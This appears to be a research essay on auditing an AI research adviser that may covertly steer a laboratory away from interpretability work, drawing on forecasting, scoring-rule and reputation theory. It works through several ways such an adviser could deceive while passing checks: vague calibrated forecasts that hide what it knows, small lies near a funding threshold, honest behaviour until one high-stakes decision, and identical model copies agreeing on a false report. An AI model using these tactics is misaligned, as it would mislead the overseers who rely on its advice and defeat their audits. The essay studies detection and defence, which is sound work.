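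Accuracy also depends on what the adviser has seen. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, had a model rank experiments by how much each would improve a system. Giving the model records of past experiments on the same system raised the correlation between its ranking and the true one from 0.51 to 0.77. If the gains roughly follow a bell curve, this is equivalent to raising its accuracy at picking the better of two experiments from about 68% to 79%. Records helped more than a stronger model or longer reasoning did.

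Predicting a result is easier than choosing what to study. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models read recent NLP papers, propose five small experiments for each and rank them. A separate AI then tried to run all of them. The models predicted the results better than a forecast based on average success rates. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, was 0.192, compared with 0.240 for that forecast (lower is better). But their first choice was the experiment that three AI judges valued most in only 38% of cases, compared with 20% for picking at random. Choosing the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well as using its ranking.

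*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that Opus 5.5 could match the best of its human experts using less than half the computing time for experiments. The model saw each experiment's results before designing the next, which an adviser choosing between two six-month projects cannot do.

### Grant reviewers

Research funders have long records of experts choosing between proposals. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Differences between applications accounted for only 18% to 29% of the variation in individual reviewers' scores. The rest came from the reviewers and from chance. Averaging all of an application's scores raised the applications' share to between 50% and 65%. To reach 75%, a common standard for good reliability, a funder would need roughly 8 to 14 reviewers per application. Reviewers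 chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed about 15% more than ordinary panel members.

Reviewers find it easier to recognize weak proposals than to choose between good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81% to 82% of the time on whether a poorer application deserved funding, but only 33% to 35% of the time on whether a top-scoring one did.

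Agreement would not prove that reviewers are right, so it helps to compare their scores with what the research later produced. Li and Agha did this in 2015 for more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health, and found that grants with better scores tended to produce more publications and citations. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20%, the range within which funders now have to choose. Among those grants, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the scores would identify the more-cited one about 54% of the time.

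These findings are compatible because panels can separate strong proposals from weak ones without being able to rank the strong ones. A laboratory asking for advice has probably already discarded its weak ideas.

### What a benchmark win leaves out

None of these studies measured the value of a research direction. Wen and colleagues recorded which of two methods won on more benchmarks, so a narrow win counted as much as a large one. The two methods also had the same purpose, whereas the adviser in the invented laboratory has to compare a detector for concealment with a set of test questions, and no benchmark applies to both.

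Citations measure attention, which also depends on fashion and the size of a field. Kanke relied on AI judges that had already seen the experiments' results. An experiment can also be useful when its predicted result does not occur. AI reviewers found the evidence informative in half of such cases among Kanke's sound experiments.

Several of the tests also left out close calls. Wen and colleagues dropped ties, Foster and colleagues dropped near-ties, and even the hardest pairs in Mule and colleagues' test were about one standard deviation apart on their leaderboards. A laboratory is most likely to want advice when two projects look equally good, so an honest adviser would probably be right less often on those choices than in these studies.

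For the invented laboratory, 64% is a reasonable guess at an honest adviser's accuracy. It is close to what the trained system achieved on the harder pairs and on the unpublished pairs, and to what leading models achieved without pilot experiments. The true figure could easily be 55% or 77%, which would make a large difference to how long a track record is needed.

### Testing all fifty choices

Suppose the adviser recommends the project it thinks is worse on all seven interpretability choices each year. On those choices it will be right only when its honest opinion would have been wrong, which is 36% of the time. Those choices are about one in seven of the total, so its overall accuracy falls by about a seventh of the 28-point difference between 64% and 36%, or 4 points, to 60%.

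Models seem able to give deliberately bad research advice. Bansal and colleagues asked them for some changes that would improve a score and for others that would make it worse but "read exactly like any other research proposal". Ideas from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 improved the score 88% of the time when it was asked to help and 15% of the time when it was asked to do harm.

In an average year, the honest adviser gets 32 of the 50 choices right and the steering adviser gets 30. Luck typically moves either number up or down by three or four, so the steering adviser would have the better record in about 30% of years.

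The auditor can flag any adviser that scores below a chosen threshold. By convention, the test should have a 5% significance level, which gives an honest adviser a 2.5% chance of scoring suspiciously low and a 2.5% chance of scoring suspiciously high. It should also have 80% power, meaning it catches a steering adviser at least 80% of the time.

Over n choices, the honest adviser's share of right answers varies around 64% with a standard deviation of √(0.64 × 0.36/n). On a bell curve, a result has a 2.5% chance of falling more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average, so the threshold goes there. For 80% power, the steering adviser's average of 60% must lie another 0.84 of its own standard deviations below the threshold. The 4-point gap has to cover both distances, which gives:

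n = [(1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36) + 0.84 × √(0.60 × 0.40)) / 0.04]² ≈ 1,140

The bell curve is an approximation. An exact test, which uses the binomial distribution for the number of right answers, needs about 1,160 choices, or 23 years at 50 choices a year, with the threshold at about 61% right. An auditor who doesn't care about suspiciously good advice could put the whole 5% at the low end and would then need about 910 choices, or 18 years.

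### Testing one area at a time

If the auditor looks only at interpretability, an honest adviser is right 64% of the time and the reversing adviser 36%. This gap is seven times as large as before. The number of choices needed shrinks with the square of the gap, so it falls by a factor of about 49, to 23 by the formula.

The approximation is less reliable with so few choices. An exact test on 23 choices would catch the steering adviser only 71% of the time. With 26 choices, the auditor can flag any adviser that gets 11 or fewer right. An honest adviser would score that low 2% of the time, and the reversing adviser 81% of the time. At seven interpretability choices a year, collecting 26 takes just under four years.

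This assumes that the auditor already suspects bias about interpretability. An auditor with no particular area in mind could sort the choices into seven research areas and test each one, but would then have seven chances of a false alarm. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by seven. The formula then gives 37 choices per area. The exact test gives 41, and 17 or fewer right would signal bias. That would take almost six years.

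The results depend heavily on how good the honest adviser is. The table gives exact-test figures, uncorrected for testing several areas, for an adviser that reverses every interpretability choice.

| Honest accuracy | Accuracy after reversing one choice in seven | Choices needed, all areas together | Choices needed, interpretability only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53.6% | about 9,550 (191 years) | about 200 (28 years) |
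| 64% | 60.0% | about 1,160 (23 years) | 26 (just under 4 years) |
| 77% | 69.3% | about 260 (5 years) | 8 (just over 1 year) |

Bias is easier to detect in a good adviser than in a poor one, because reversing good advice makes the results worse by a larger amount. If honest advice is barely better than a coin toss, as grant scores are among strong applications, biasing it hardly changes the track record. The laboratory then loses little by following biased advice on any one choice, but a research area still suffers if every choice goes against it.

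The auditor doesn't have to wait for all 26 results. One rule is to flag the adviser as soon as its wrong recommendations on interpretability outnumber the right ones by seven, and to clear it as soon as the right ones outnumber the wrong ones by three. If an honest adviser is right 64% of the time, this rule would catch the reversing adviser 82% of the time and flag an honest one 1.5% of the time. A decision would take an average of 19 choices for the reversing adviser and 10 for an honest one. Repeating the ordinary test after each result would be a mistake, because each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm.

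### An adviser that only discourages

An adviser biased against interpretability need not reverse its judgment on every choice, since it will sometimes think the other project is better anyway. If interpretability is the better option half the time and the adviser always recommends the alternative, its accuracy in the area falls from 64% to 50%. Reversing every judgment would lower it to 36%. Detecting the fall to 50% from accuracy alone would take about 100 interpretability choices, or 14 years. Testing all areas together would take about 95 years.

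The auditor can expose this adviser much faster by checking the direction of its mistakes, looking only at cases where the interpretability project turned out to be better. An honest adviser that is 64% accurate in both directions would have recommended against that project in 36% of these cases, while the steering adviser does so every time. The honest adviser has a 0.36⁴, or 1.7%, chance of doing this four times in a row, so four such cases are enough, or six with the correction for testing seven areas. If the interpretability project is better half the time, the laboratory would collect these cases in one to two years.

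An honest adviser that underrates interpretability could fail the same test. If it recommends against the better project 70% of the time in that area, it has a 24% chance of doing so four times in a row. An auditor can use the test to detect bias, but would need other evidence to tell whether the adviser intended it.

### When the assumptions fail

The weakest assumption is that the auditor knows how accurate honest advice would be. Wen and colleagues measured 64.4% accuracy on 45 pairs, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 50% to 77%, a range far wider than the 4 points at issue. If honest accuracy were 60%, the test on all fifty choices would flag an honest adviser 80% of the time.

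Testing a single area leaves more room for error, and accuracy also differs between areas. The accuracy of the models that Bansal and colleagues tested varied widely by task. For example, GPT-6 Astra's predictions had an R² (the share of variation that two sets of numbers have in common) of 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another. If interpretability projects are hard to judge and an honest adviser is right about them only half the time, the test on 26 choices would wrongly flag it as biased 28% of the time. Because accuracy differs between areas, the adviser's record in other areas is also a poor standard for comparison.

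The calculation also treats the fifty choices as independent. If one unexpected discovery makes four interpretability projects succeed, the auditor should count an adviser's doubts about all four as closer to one mistake than four.

Two other assumptions are that the auditor eventually learns which option was better in every choice, and that the adviser cannot tell which choices will be scored. But laboratories seldom try the project they reject, and the adviser might save its deception for the choices that matter most. If either assumption fails, even a long and good record could be misleading.

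Finally, the adviser has to stay the same for the whole period. Developers now replace their models within months, and access to new experimental records can change the accuracy of even an unchanged model. A laboratory that uses each model for one year will have about 50 choices from it, seven of them about interpretability.

Laboratories could get around this by pooling their records. In a year, 23 laboratories of the same size using the same adviser would make about 1,150 choices, and four of them would make 28 choices about interpretability. Pooling works only if the adviser slants its advice the same way at each laboratory. The laboratories would still have to wait for the projects to finish, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by then.

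## Can an adviser pass accuracy tests and still mislead?

If an auditor scores recommendations only as right or wrong, an adviser that is almost certain gets the same mark as one that is nearly indifferent. The auditor could score probability forecasts instead, but an adviser can pass the standard test of such forecasts while hiding almost everything it knows about a research area.

We assume for now that other laboratories eventually try every direction, so the auditor learns how each one turned out, including those the laboratory rejected.

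### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage it uses. To measure this, the auditor groups the forecasts by stated probability and compares each probability with the share of successes in its group:

calibration error = Σ (n_f / n) × |s_f − f|

Here n is the total number of forecasts, n_f is the number that gave probability f, and s_f is the share of the directions in those n_f forecasts that succeeded. The sum runs over every probability the adviser used. The adviser passes if the error is below a chosen margin. The margin can't be zero, because even a perfect forecaster will have some error by chance. After a single forecast of 80%, for example, the error is either 20 or 80 percentage points.

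The Brier score, which Kanke used, compares each forecast f_i with its outcome x_i, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (f_i − x_i)²

Lower is better. If a direction's true chance of success is p and the adviser states f, the expected score is:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The adviser cannot control the first term, and the second is zero only when f equals p. An adviser that cares only about its score therefore does best by stating its true belief, which makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*. But if it also cares which directions the laboratory funds, it may accept a worse score to influence that choice.

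### Calling everything 50%

Suppose the laboratory is considering 20 directions in interpretability, the area the invented adviser wants neglected. The adviser knows that ten of them have an 80% chance of success and the other ten have a 20% chance. The laboratory funds any direction given more than a 60% chance of success, which makes sense if each direction costs 60% of what a success is worth.

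Suppose a laboratory is considering 20 research directions, ten of them good. An honest adviser gives each good direction an 80% chance of success and each of the others 20%, and the laboratory funds the ten good ones. A misleading adviser gives all 20 a 50% chance. On average ten of the 20 would succeed, so its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the laboratory funds none of them.

The vague forecasts are even more likely to pass than the honest ones. Over these 20 directions, chance alone produces an average calibration error of about 6.9 percentage points for the vague forecasts and 9.7 for the honest ones. The error is smaller for the vague forecasts because the adviser pools the two groups, so good luck in one can cancel bad luck in the other.

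Jain and Perchet (2026) work out in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* how far an informed adviser can mislead while still passing a calibration test. In their introductory example, each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before. An honest forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A vaguer forecaster mixes some of the days together and says 60% or 40%. Over the example's ten days, both are perfectly calibrated, but a third forecaster who says 100% or 0% fails the test.

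Their general result is that the forecasts with which an informed adviser can pass in the long run are exactly those it can make by pooling. Pooling means grouping cases with different true probabilities and stating the group's average for each case. Mathematicians call the resulting set of forecasts a *mean-preserving contraction* of the true ones. Calibration therefore prevents an adviser from exaggerating but still allows it to be vague.

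Jain and Perchet apply this to a financial platform whose users stay longer when its forecasts are vague. The true chance that the market is in a good state is always 5% or 95%. The platform also benefits from a reputation for precision, so it compromises and announces 15% or 85%. It randomly gives the wrong one of these two forecasts one time in nine, so the market is in a good state exactly as often as each forecast says.

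They also show that the adviser gains as much as it would if it could publicly commit in advance to a rule for what to reveal, a problem economists call *Bayesian persuasion*. The laboratory would normally doubt that a self-interested adviser was following such a rule. But if the adviser has to stay calibrated, the laboratory can trust that events forecast at 50% happen about half the time, so it acts on the forecast.

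The result depends on the assumptions that outcomes follow a stable long-run pattern, that the adviser would lose more than it could gain by failing the test, and that the decision-maker accepts its forecasts as stated while it is passing. A real laboratory could be more suspicious and might notice that the adviser's forecasts run from 5% to 95% in other areas but are always 50% in interpretability. This would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove that the adviser is misleading the laboratory, since models predict some research tasks far better than others, as Bansal and colleagues found.

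Looking back at the results would not reveal the problem either. Jain and Perchet prove that someone who acts on calibrated forecasts could not have done better in the long run by always responding differently to a given forecast. Funding all 20 directions would have cost the laboratory the value of 12 successes and produced about ten, so funding none was better. Funding only the ten good ones would have cost the value of six successes and produced eight, but the forecasts did not show which ones they were.

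The laboratory could instead ignore the stated numbers and learn from experience what tends to follow each forecast. Jain and Perchet show that this can make things worse. In their example, an adviser uses the labels "low" and "high" honestly for the first half of the relationship and then swaps them. The decision-maker is slow to notice the change because it relies on the whole record, and the adviser's average payoff rises from 2 to about 2.5.

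### How much does the Brier score reveal?

The Brier score, unlike the calibration test, gets worse when the adviser withholds information. The honest forecasts have an expected score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, while the 50% forecasts have an expected score of 0.16 + 0.3² = 0.25.

However, an honest adviser that couldn't tell good directions from bad ones would also score 0.25. The two scores differ because of *sharpness*, which is how far forecasts depart from the average rate and so separate good options from bad ones. An auditor would have reason to suspect a score of 0.25 only if they knew that this adviser could have been sharper.

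The adviser can also get the same result while giving up less sharpness. It could state 60% for the ten good directions and five of the bad ones, since nine of those 15 succeed on average, and an honest 20% for the other five. The laboratory still funds nothing, because no forecast is above 60%, but the expected Brier score is now 0.22. No calibrated set of forecasts capped at 60% can score better.

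Pooling can also promote an area. If the adviser groups the ten good directions with four bad ones, it can truthfully report an average of 63%, and the laboratory funds all 14.

| Forecasts for the 20 directions | Directions funded | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten at 80%, ten at 20% (honest) | 10 | 0.16 |
| All at 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fifteen at 60%, five at 20% | 0 | 0.22 |
| Fourteen at 63%, six at 20% | 14 | 0.21 |

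All four sets of forecasts are calibrated. Rewarding the adviser for a good Brier score would discourage the last three sets, but only if the reward mattered enough to it. Moving from the first row to the third worsens the adviser's score by 0.06 per direction, or 1.2 over all 20, and stops ten projects. If stopping a project is worth more than 0.12 points to the adviser, it will accept the worse score to stop them. Jain and Perchet leave open which tests would make honesty the best policy for an adviser with a stake in the decision.

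### Can a test show how much an adviser knows?

A vague forecast could come from ignorance or concealment, so an auditor would like a test that shows how much the adviser knows. Economists and statisticians have studied a related problem, in which a tester tries to find out whether a self-proclaimed expert knows anything.

If it rains on half of all days, someone who always forecasts a 50% chance of rain is calibrated, even if they can't tell which days will be wet. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved a much stronger result in 1998. A forecaster who knows nothing can eventually become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes by making some forecasts at random. This works even if an opponent who sees all the earlier forecasts chooses the outcomes.

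One way to do this is to choose randomly between two neighboring forecasts. Suppose events that the forecaster gave a 40% chance have happened more than 40% of the time, and events it gave a 50% chance have happened less than 50% of the time. For the next event, it picks one of these two numbers at random. If the event happens, the forecaster's record gets worse if it picked 40% and better if it picked 50%. If the event doesn't happen, the reverse is true. With the right odds of picking each number, the expected effects nearly cancel whether or not the event happens.

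*A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) calls a test *manipulable* if an ignorant expert can pass it with high probability whatever the outcomes are. Calibration tests are manipulable, and Sandroni showed in 2003 that so is every other test that uses a limited number of forecasts and outcomes and is likely to pass an expert who states the true probabilities.

The proof treats the test as a game between the expert and nature, which chooses the probabilities of the outcomes. An expert that knew those probabilities could announce them and would probably pass, because the test rarely rejects true forecasts. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, then implies that some random mixture of forecasts does almost as well whatever probabilities nature chooses, so the expert can use that mixture without knowing anything about them.

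Later work extended the result to tests that run forever. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, point out that these proofs show that a way of cheating exists but not how to carry it out. The cheating expert also has to know the test in advance.

The result does not apply to some tests. Most tests are *prequential*, meaning they use only the forecasts the expert actually made and the outcomes that followed. Olszewski and Sandroni instead require the expert to provide a complete theory at the start, with a probability for the next outcome after every possible history, including histories that never happen. They construct a test of such theories that a truthful expert is certain to pass and that no ignorant expert can be sure of passing.

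This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Every method of bluffing fails on a topologically large set of outcome sequences, but the result does not give the probability of catching a bluffer. An expert who can narrow the truth down to a finite list of possible processes can still bluff in a way that is very likely to pass, whichever of them is true.

Sandroni and Shmaya found another exception to the impossibility result. If the order of the outcomes carries no information, as with repeated tosses of a coin of unknown bias, and the tester has infinitely many outcomes, a prequential test can separate experts from bluffers. The impossibility result still holds for any finite amount of data, so this exception can't help a laboratory in practice.

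*Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, which Whitmeyer and Zhang posted in December 2026, defines an expert differently, as someone who knows how to find things out. The tester offers a fee, and whoever accepts must name the least likely outcome and pay a penalty if that outcome happens. An expert can first run a pilot study. In the paper's example, this lowers the risk of paying the penalty from one-half to three-eighths, so the pilot is worth running if the penalty is more than eight times its cost.

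The tester can then set the fee so that experts always accept and impostors with certain beliefs refuse. But no contract that every expert accepts will deter every impostor, and if experts cannot learn anything new, no such contract will deter any. An AI adviser that can run experiments fits this idea of expertise, but the contract works only on an adviser that wants the money.

An informed but biased adviser doesn't need these bluffing schemes, because it could pass by telling the truth. The theorems still matter to an auditor because they show that good calibration is not evidence of knowledge. Even a test that caught every ignorant adviser would fail both an honest adviser that knew nothing about interpretability and one that was pretending to know nothing, so an auditor couldn't use it to tell them apart.

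Forecast scores are still useful despite these theorems. An adviser that couldn't tell the 20 directions apart could be calibrated by saying 50% for each, but it could not expect to get a Brier score of 0.16, which requires knowing which ones are good. A good score in an area over many forecasts is therefore real evidence that the adviser knows something about it. A poor score is harder to interpret, because the adviser may lack knowledge or be hiding it.

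### Comparison with a rival forecaster

An auditor can use a second forecaster's predictions to test how sharp forecasts in an area could have been. Suppose the second forecaster rates the same 20 directions at 80% or 20%. If 50% is the best anyone can do, its forecasts will favor the actual outcome for only about half of the directions, with a 2% chance of favoring it for 15 or more. If its probabilities are correct, that chance is 80%. Twenty outcomes are therefore enough for a reasonable test, far fewer than the calculation from overall accuracy required.

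The rival doesn't have to know everything. If its calibrated forecasts were only 65% and 35%, the test would need about 85 outcomes. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) makes the more general point that combining several calibrated forecasts can guide decisions better than the best single forecaster can. A laboratory that saw both sets of forecasts could fund the directions that the rival rated 80%, even though the adviser rated them 50%.

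Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, turn such comparisons into a contract. Each forecaster receives a small bonus plus the difference between its own Brier score and its rival's, with scores scaled so that higher is better. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can expect to earn at least the bonus, whatever the rival does. One who knows nothing might lose money if its rival is well informed, so it will refuse the contract if it judges by the worst case. This works even if the forecasters are scored on a single outcome.

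But if two ignorant forecasters give identical forecasts, their scores cancel out and both collect the bonus. Two copies of the same AI model would give nearly identical forecasts, so they would make poor rivals. Barreras and Riascos describe the earlier results on comparative tests as mixed. In one, by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, a tester who knows that at least one forecaster is informed can identify that forecaster with high probability. In another, by Olszewski and Sandroni, two ignorant forecasters can both pass without coordinating, even if the tester has unlimited data.

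If a rival forecasts better than the adviser, that proves only that better forecasts were possible. The adviser may have done its best with less knowledge. That explanation is less plausible if the adviser is the stronger model, has read the same papers and usually forecasts better than the rival in other areas.

### An adviser that waits for the large decisions

An adviser could also change its policy, telling the truth for years and then misleading the laboratory once, when the decision is important enough. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. The other person becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations can then gain by choosing to "cash in" on that reputation. According to *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), in this model and a later version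 by Bénabou and Laroque, an adviser with opposed interests sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

A simplified model shows when an adviser gains more by waiting to lie. Suppose the laboratory follows the adviser's recommendations until it catches a lie, then stops using the adviser. Let s be what the adviser gains by lying about the current decision, q the chance that the laboratory catches the lie, and V what the adviser expects to gain from later decisions if the laboratory keeps using it. Telling the truth now is worth V, and lying is worth s + (1 − q)V. The adviser therefore lies when s is greater than qV.

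Suppose the adviser faces 49 small decisions, each worth 1 to it, and then a large one worth 20. If the laboratory catches 10% of lies, lying about a small decision gains the adviser 1 but loses it an expected 0.1 × 20 = 2 in future gains. So the adviser tells the truth 49 times and lies about the fiftieth decision. Until then its record looks just like an honest adviser's, so the record gives no evidence of what it will do next.

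If the laboratory catches only 4% of lies, the adviser lies from the start. In this example, the adviser gains by waiting only if the large decision is worth more than 1/q small ones, where q is the chance of catching a lie. It is very hard to prove that a single piece of research advice is dishonest, so q might be 1% or less. A hostile adviser would then have little reason to wait unless one decision was worth more than a hundred small ones, and its dishonesty would gradually show up in its record. Checking small decisions more closely would raise q and make the adviser behave better on them, but its good behavior would then be weaker evidence of how it would behave on large ones.

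Concern for reputation can also distort honest advice. In Morris's model, a decision-maker thinks the adviser might be biased toward one option. For example, a biased adviser might always recommend against interpretability, while an honest one reports its true opinion and is right 64% of the time. A recommendation in favor must then come from an honest adviser, so the laboratory can give it a 64% chance of being right. It can give a recommendation against interpretability a 61% chance if it is 90% sure that the adviser is honest, and a 55% chance if it is only 50% sure.

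If the adviser and the laboratory will work together again, recommending against interpretability lowers the adviser's reputation even if the recommendation proves correct. An honest adviser that wants the laboratory to listen to it later therefore has a reason to recommend interpretability against its own judgment. Morris shows that if the concern for reputation is strong enough, the advice carries no information. An auditor who penalizes the adviser for every recommendation against interpretability could create the same problem.

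An adviser with a hidden bias has a reason to behave well until the most important decisions if it starts on small ones and is trusted with larger ones as its record grows. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a model in which the stakes rise this way, although there the decision-maker is the one who may have a hidden bias. The prospect of larger decisions later gives a biased decision-maker a similar reason to cooperate early on. The greater the potential conflict, the smaller the stakes start and the faster they grow. This keeps information flowing between the two sides, but it isn't meant to expose the bias early.

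The laboratory could instead make the stakes unpredictable. If the adviser can't tell the large decision from the 49 small ones, each is worth an average of 1.38 to it, and it gains nothing by waiting. (With equal stakes, V can never exceed s/q, so s is never less than qV.) A hostile adviser would then lie from the start, mostly about small decisions, where mistakes do the laboratory little harm. The laboratory should also avoid revealing when it plans to replace the adviser, because an adviser that expects no further decisions has no reason to protect its reputation. The laboratory could also divide a large commitment into stages, so that no single recommendation is worth much more than the rest.

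Hiding the stakes from a capable model would be difficult, since high stakes often revealed that the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios were tests. A laboratory could mix its real questions with equally serious-looking ones about decisions it isn't making, but it would need budgets, deadlines and background documents convincing enough that the adviser couldn't tell them apart.

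## How can advice be scored when only the chosen direction is tried?

If an adviser's lie stops a project from getting funded, the laboratory usually doesn't try the project, so nobody finds out that the adviser lied.

Suppose the invented laboratory can fund either the test questions or the detector. The test questions have a 70% chance of giving a usable result within a year, and the detector has an 80% chance. The adviser knows this but reports 70% for the test questions and 10% for the detector, so the laboratory funds the test questions. Over many such choices, funded projects would succeed as often as the adviser said, and the laboratory would have no results to contradict the 10% because the rejected projects would never be tried.

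The Brier score, where lower is better, hardly discourages this. An honest adviser gets the detector funded and expects a score of 0.16, while the lying adviser gets the test questions funded and expects 0.21. The 0.05 gap exists only because the detector's outcome is more predictable, and it would be the same if the lying adviser had given the detector a 69% chance instead of 10%.

### Always funding the top-rated project

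Scoring for accuracy rewards lying when the better project is less predictable, even if the adviser doesn't care which project is chosen. In a 2010 example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, one option has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%. An honest adviser gets the first one chosen and expects a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. If it rates the first option at 20% instead, the decision-maker chooses the second, and the adviser expects 0.19 because the second option's outcome is easier to predict.

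Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always picks the top-rated option, no scoring rule can make complete honesty the adviser's single best policy. This is because the adviser can change its forecast for an untried option without affecting its score, as long as the choice stays the same.

*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes a partial solution. It amounts to giving the adviser one point if the chosen project succeeds and, either way, subtracting the squared error of its forecast for that project. If the project's chance of success is p, an honest adviser scores p² on average. That is 0.64 for the detector (p = 0.8) and 0.49 for the test questions (p = 0.7), so an adviser with no other stake in the choice scores best by recommending the detector. But the forecast for the rejected project is still never tested, and the laboratory has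 to define success in advance, which is hard in research.

Advisers can also gain by lying when they take turns revising a shared forecast and earn points for improving it. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a 67% chance of making a profit and wind 40%. The last expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 33%. If the expert says so, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing, having improved only the forecast for solar, which the company doesn't try. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and rewards the expert for correcting the solar forecast.

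### Sometimes funding the other project

Chen and Kash's remedy is to give every option some chance of being picked. In its simplest form, the decision-maker divides the adviser's score by the chance that the tried option had:

decision score = ordinary score / chance of picking that option

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If every question has some chance of being graded, and rarely graded questions count for proportionally more, students will on average get the same grade as if the assistant had graded everything.

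Suppose the laboratory funds the top-rated project 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. If the adviser reports 70% and 10%, the laboratory usually funds the test questions, but one time in ten it funds the detector and multiplies the score by ten. The detector forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.16 + (0.8 − 0.1)² = 0.65. The expected total is:

0.9 × (0.21 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.65 / 0.1) = 0.86

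An honest adviser expects a score of 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.37, so the lie worsens the expected score by 0.49 points. This difference doesn't depend on how rarely the laboratory funds the lower-rated project, as long as it sometimes does.

A smaller lie would also work. If the adviser reports 69% for the detector, the test questions still rank first, and the lie worsens its expected score by only (0.8 − 0.69)², or about 0.012 points. The chance that the laboratory funds the test questions rises from 10% to 90%. An adviser would tell this lie if it valued getting the test questions funded, rather than the detector, at more than about 0.015 points.

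The laboratory also loses some successes by making some choices at random. With an honest adviser, it would fund the lower-rated project in five of its 50 choices each year. If the two projects always had chances of success of 80% and 70%, it would lose half a success a year on average. If the chances were 80% and 20%, it would lose three. Hudson objects in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose.

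Making the random choices rarer saves money but makes the scores noisier. For the adviser that reports 10%, the total score would have a standard deviation of 0.37 if the laboratory tried both projects every time. With a 10% chance of trying the lower-rated one, the standard deviation rises to 2.1, mostly because of occasional penalties of 8.1 points. Measuring the average score as precisely as when both projects are tried would then take about 34 times as many choices. With a 1% chance, it would take about 380 times as many.

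The method works well in computer simulations, where a poor choice does little harm. In Wang and Pfeiffer's *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), simulated agents with different information took turns revising forecasts and learned from their scores. When the system chose at random and rescaled the scores, the agents quickly learned to report accurately. When it always picked the top-rated option, they learned to manipulate the system, although its decisions were often still surprisingly good.

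### Paying for the adviser's stake

None of these scoring rules allows for an adviser that wants a particular project funded. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) addresses this problem. In one example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless the chance of rain is too high, in which case the town will rent a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

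Boutilier's *compensation rule* pays the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision, so the forecaster's total is just the score. The rule isn't enough by itself for a laboratory, because the mayor learns whether it rained wherever the ceremony is held, while a laboratory doesn't learn how an untried project would have turned out. The laboratory would have to combine the rule with something like random choice.

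Suppose the adviser gains 0.3 points if the laboratory funds the test questions. By falsely reporting 69% for the detector, it gains 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 points and loses 0.012. If the laboratory deducts 0.3 points whenever it funds the test questions, the gain disappears and the adviser does better by reporting honestly. If the laboratory thinks the adviser gains only 0.2 points and deducts that much, lying still gains the adviser 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 points, more than the 0.012 it loses.

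Boutilier shows that small mistakes about the expert's stake do limited harm. If the decision-maker knows each of the expert's possible benefits to within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. The limit falls to δ if the decision-maker always uses the same point in the range, such as the middle. Lying is most tempting where the decision-maker is nearly indifferent between the options, so any remaining lies tend to do it little harm.

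Nobody knows, though, whether an AI adviser has a stake in the decision, or how many points that stake is worth. The laboratory could ask, but an adviser that lies about projects might lie about this too. Boutilier's advice to choose experts whose interests are small or match the decision-maker's is sensible, but an auditor would need a way to find them that doesn't rely on asking.

### Setting two advisers against each other

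Hudson shows that using two advisers can make random choice unnecessary. Each adviser's score is its own accuracy minus its rival's, so one gains what the other loses. Making the outcome more predictable would improve both advisers' accuracy equally, so neither can raise its score that way. In one version, the laboratory funds the project that receives the highest forecast from either adviser.

Suppose both advisers rate the detector at 10%. The laboratory then funds the test questions, and both advisers score zero. If one adviser switches to the true 80%, the laboratory funds the detector, and that adviser expects to beat its rival by 0.49 points. If both say 69%, an adviser that switches to 80% still expects to gain 0.012 points. Hudson proves that whenever neither adviser can gain by changing its forecasts alone, the laboratory funds the best project and both forecasts for it are accurate.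 The advisers gain nothing by lying about the other projects.

In a small simulated environment, Hudson trained models for ordinary accuracy and let their forecasts influence which action a simulated user took. The models learned to steer the user toward predictable actions. Models trained to compete did not, and competitive training also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned.

The theory assumes that both advisers have the same information and no stake in the decision. Two copies of one model would have the same information, but if they had a stake, they would probably share that too. If both falsely say 69% for the detector, a copy that switched to the truth would gain 0.012 points but lose the outcome it wanted. Neither copy has a reason to switch if the outcome is worth more to it than those points, and both can settle on the false report without communicating.

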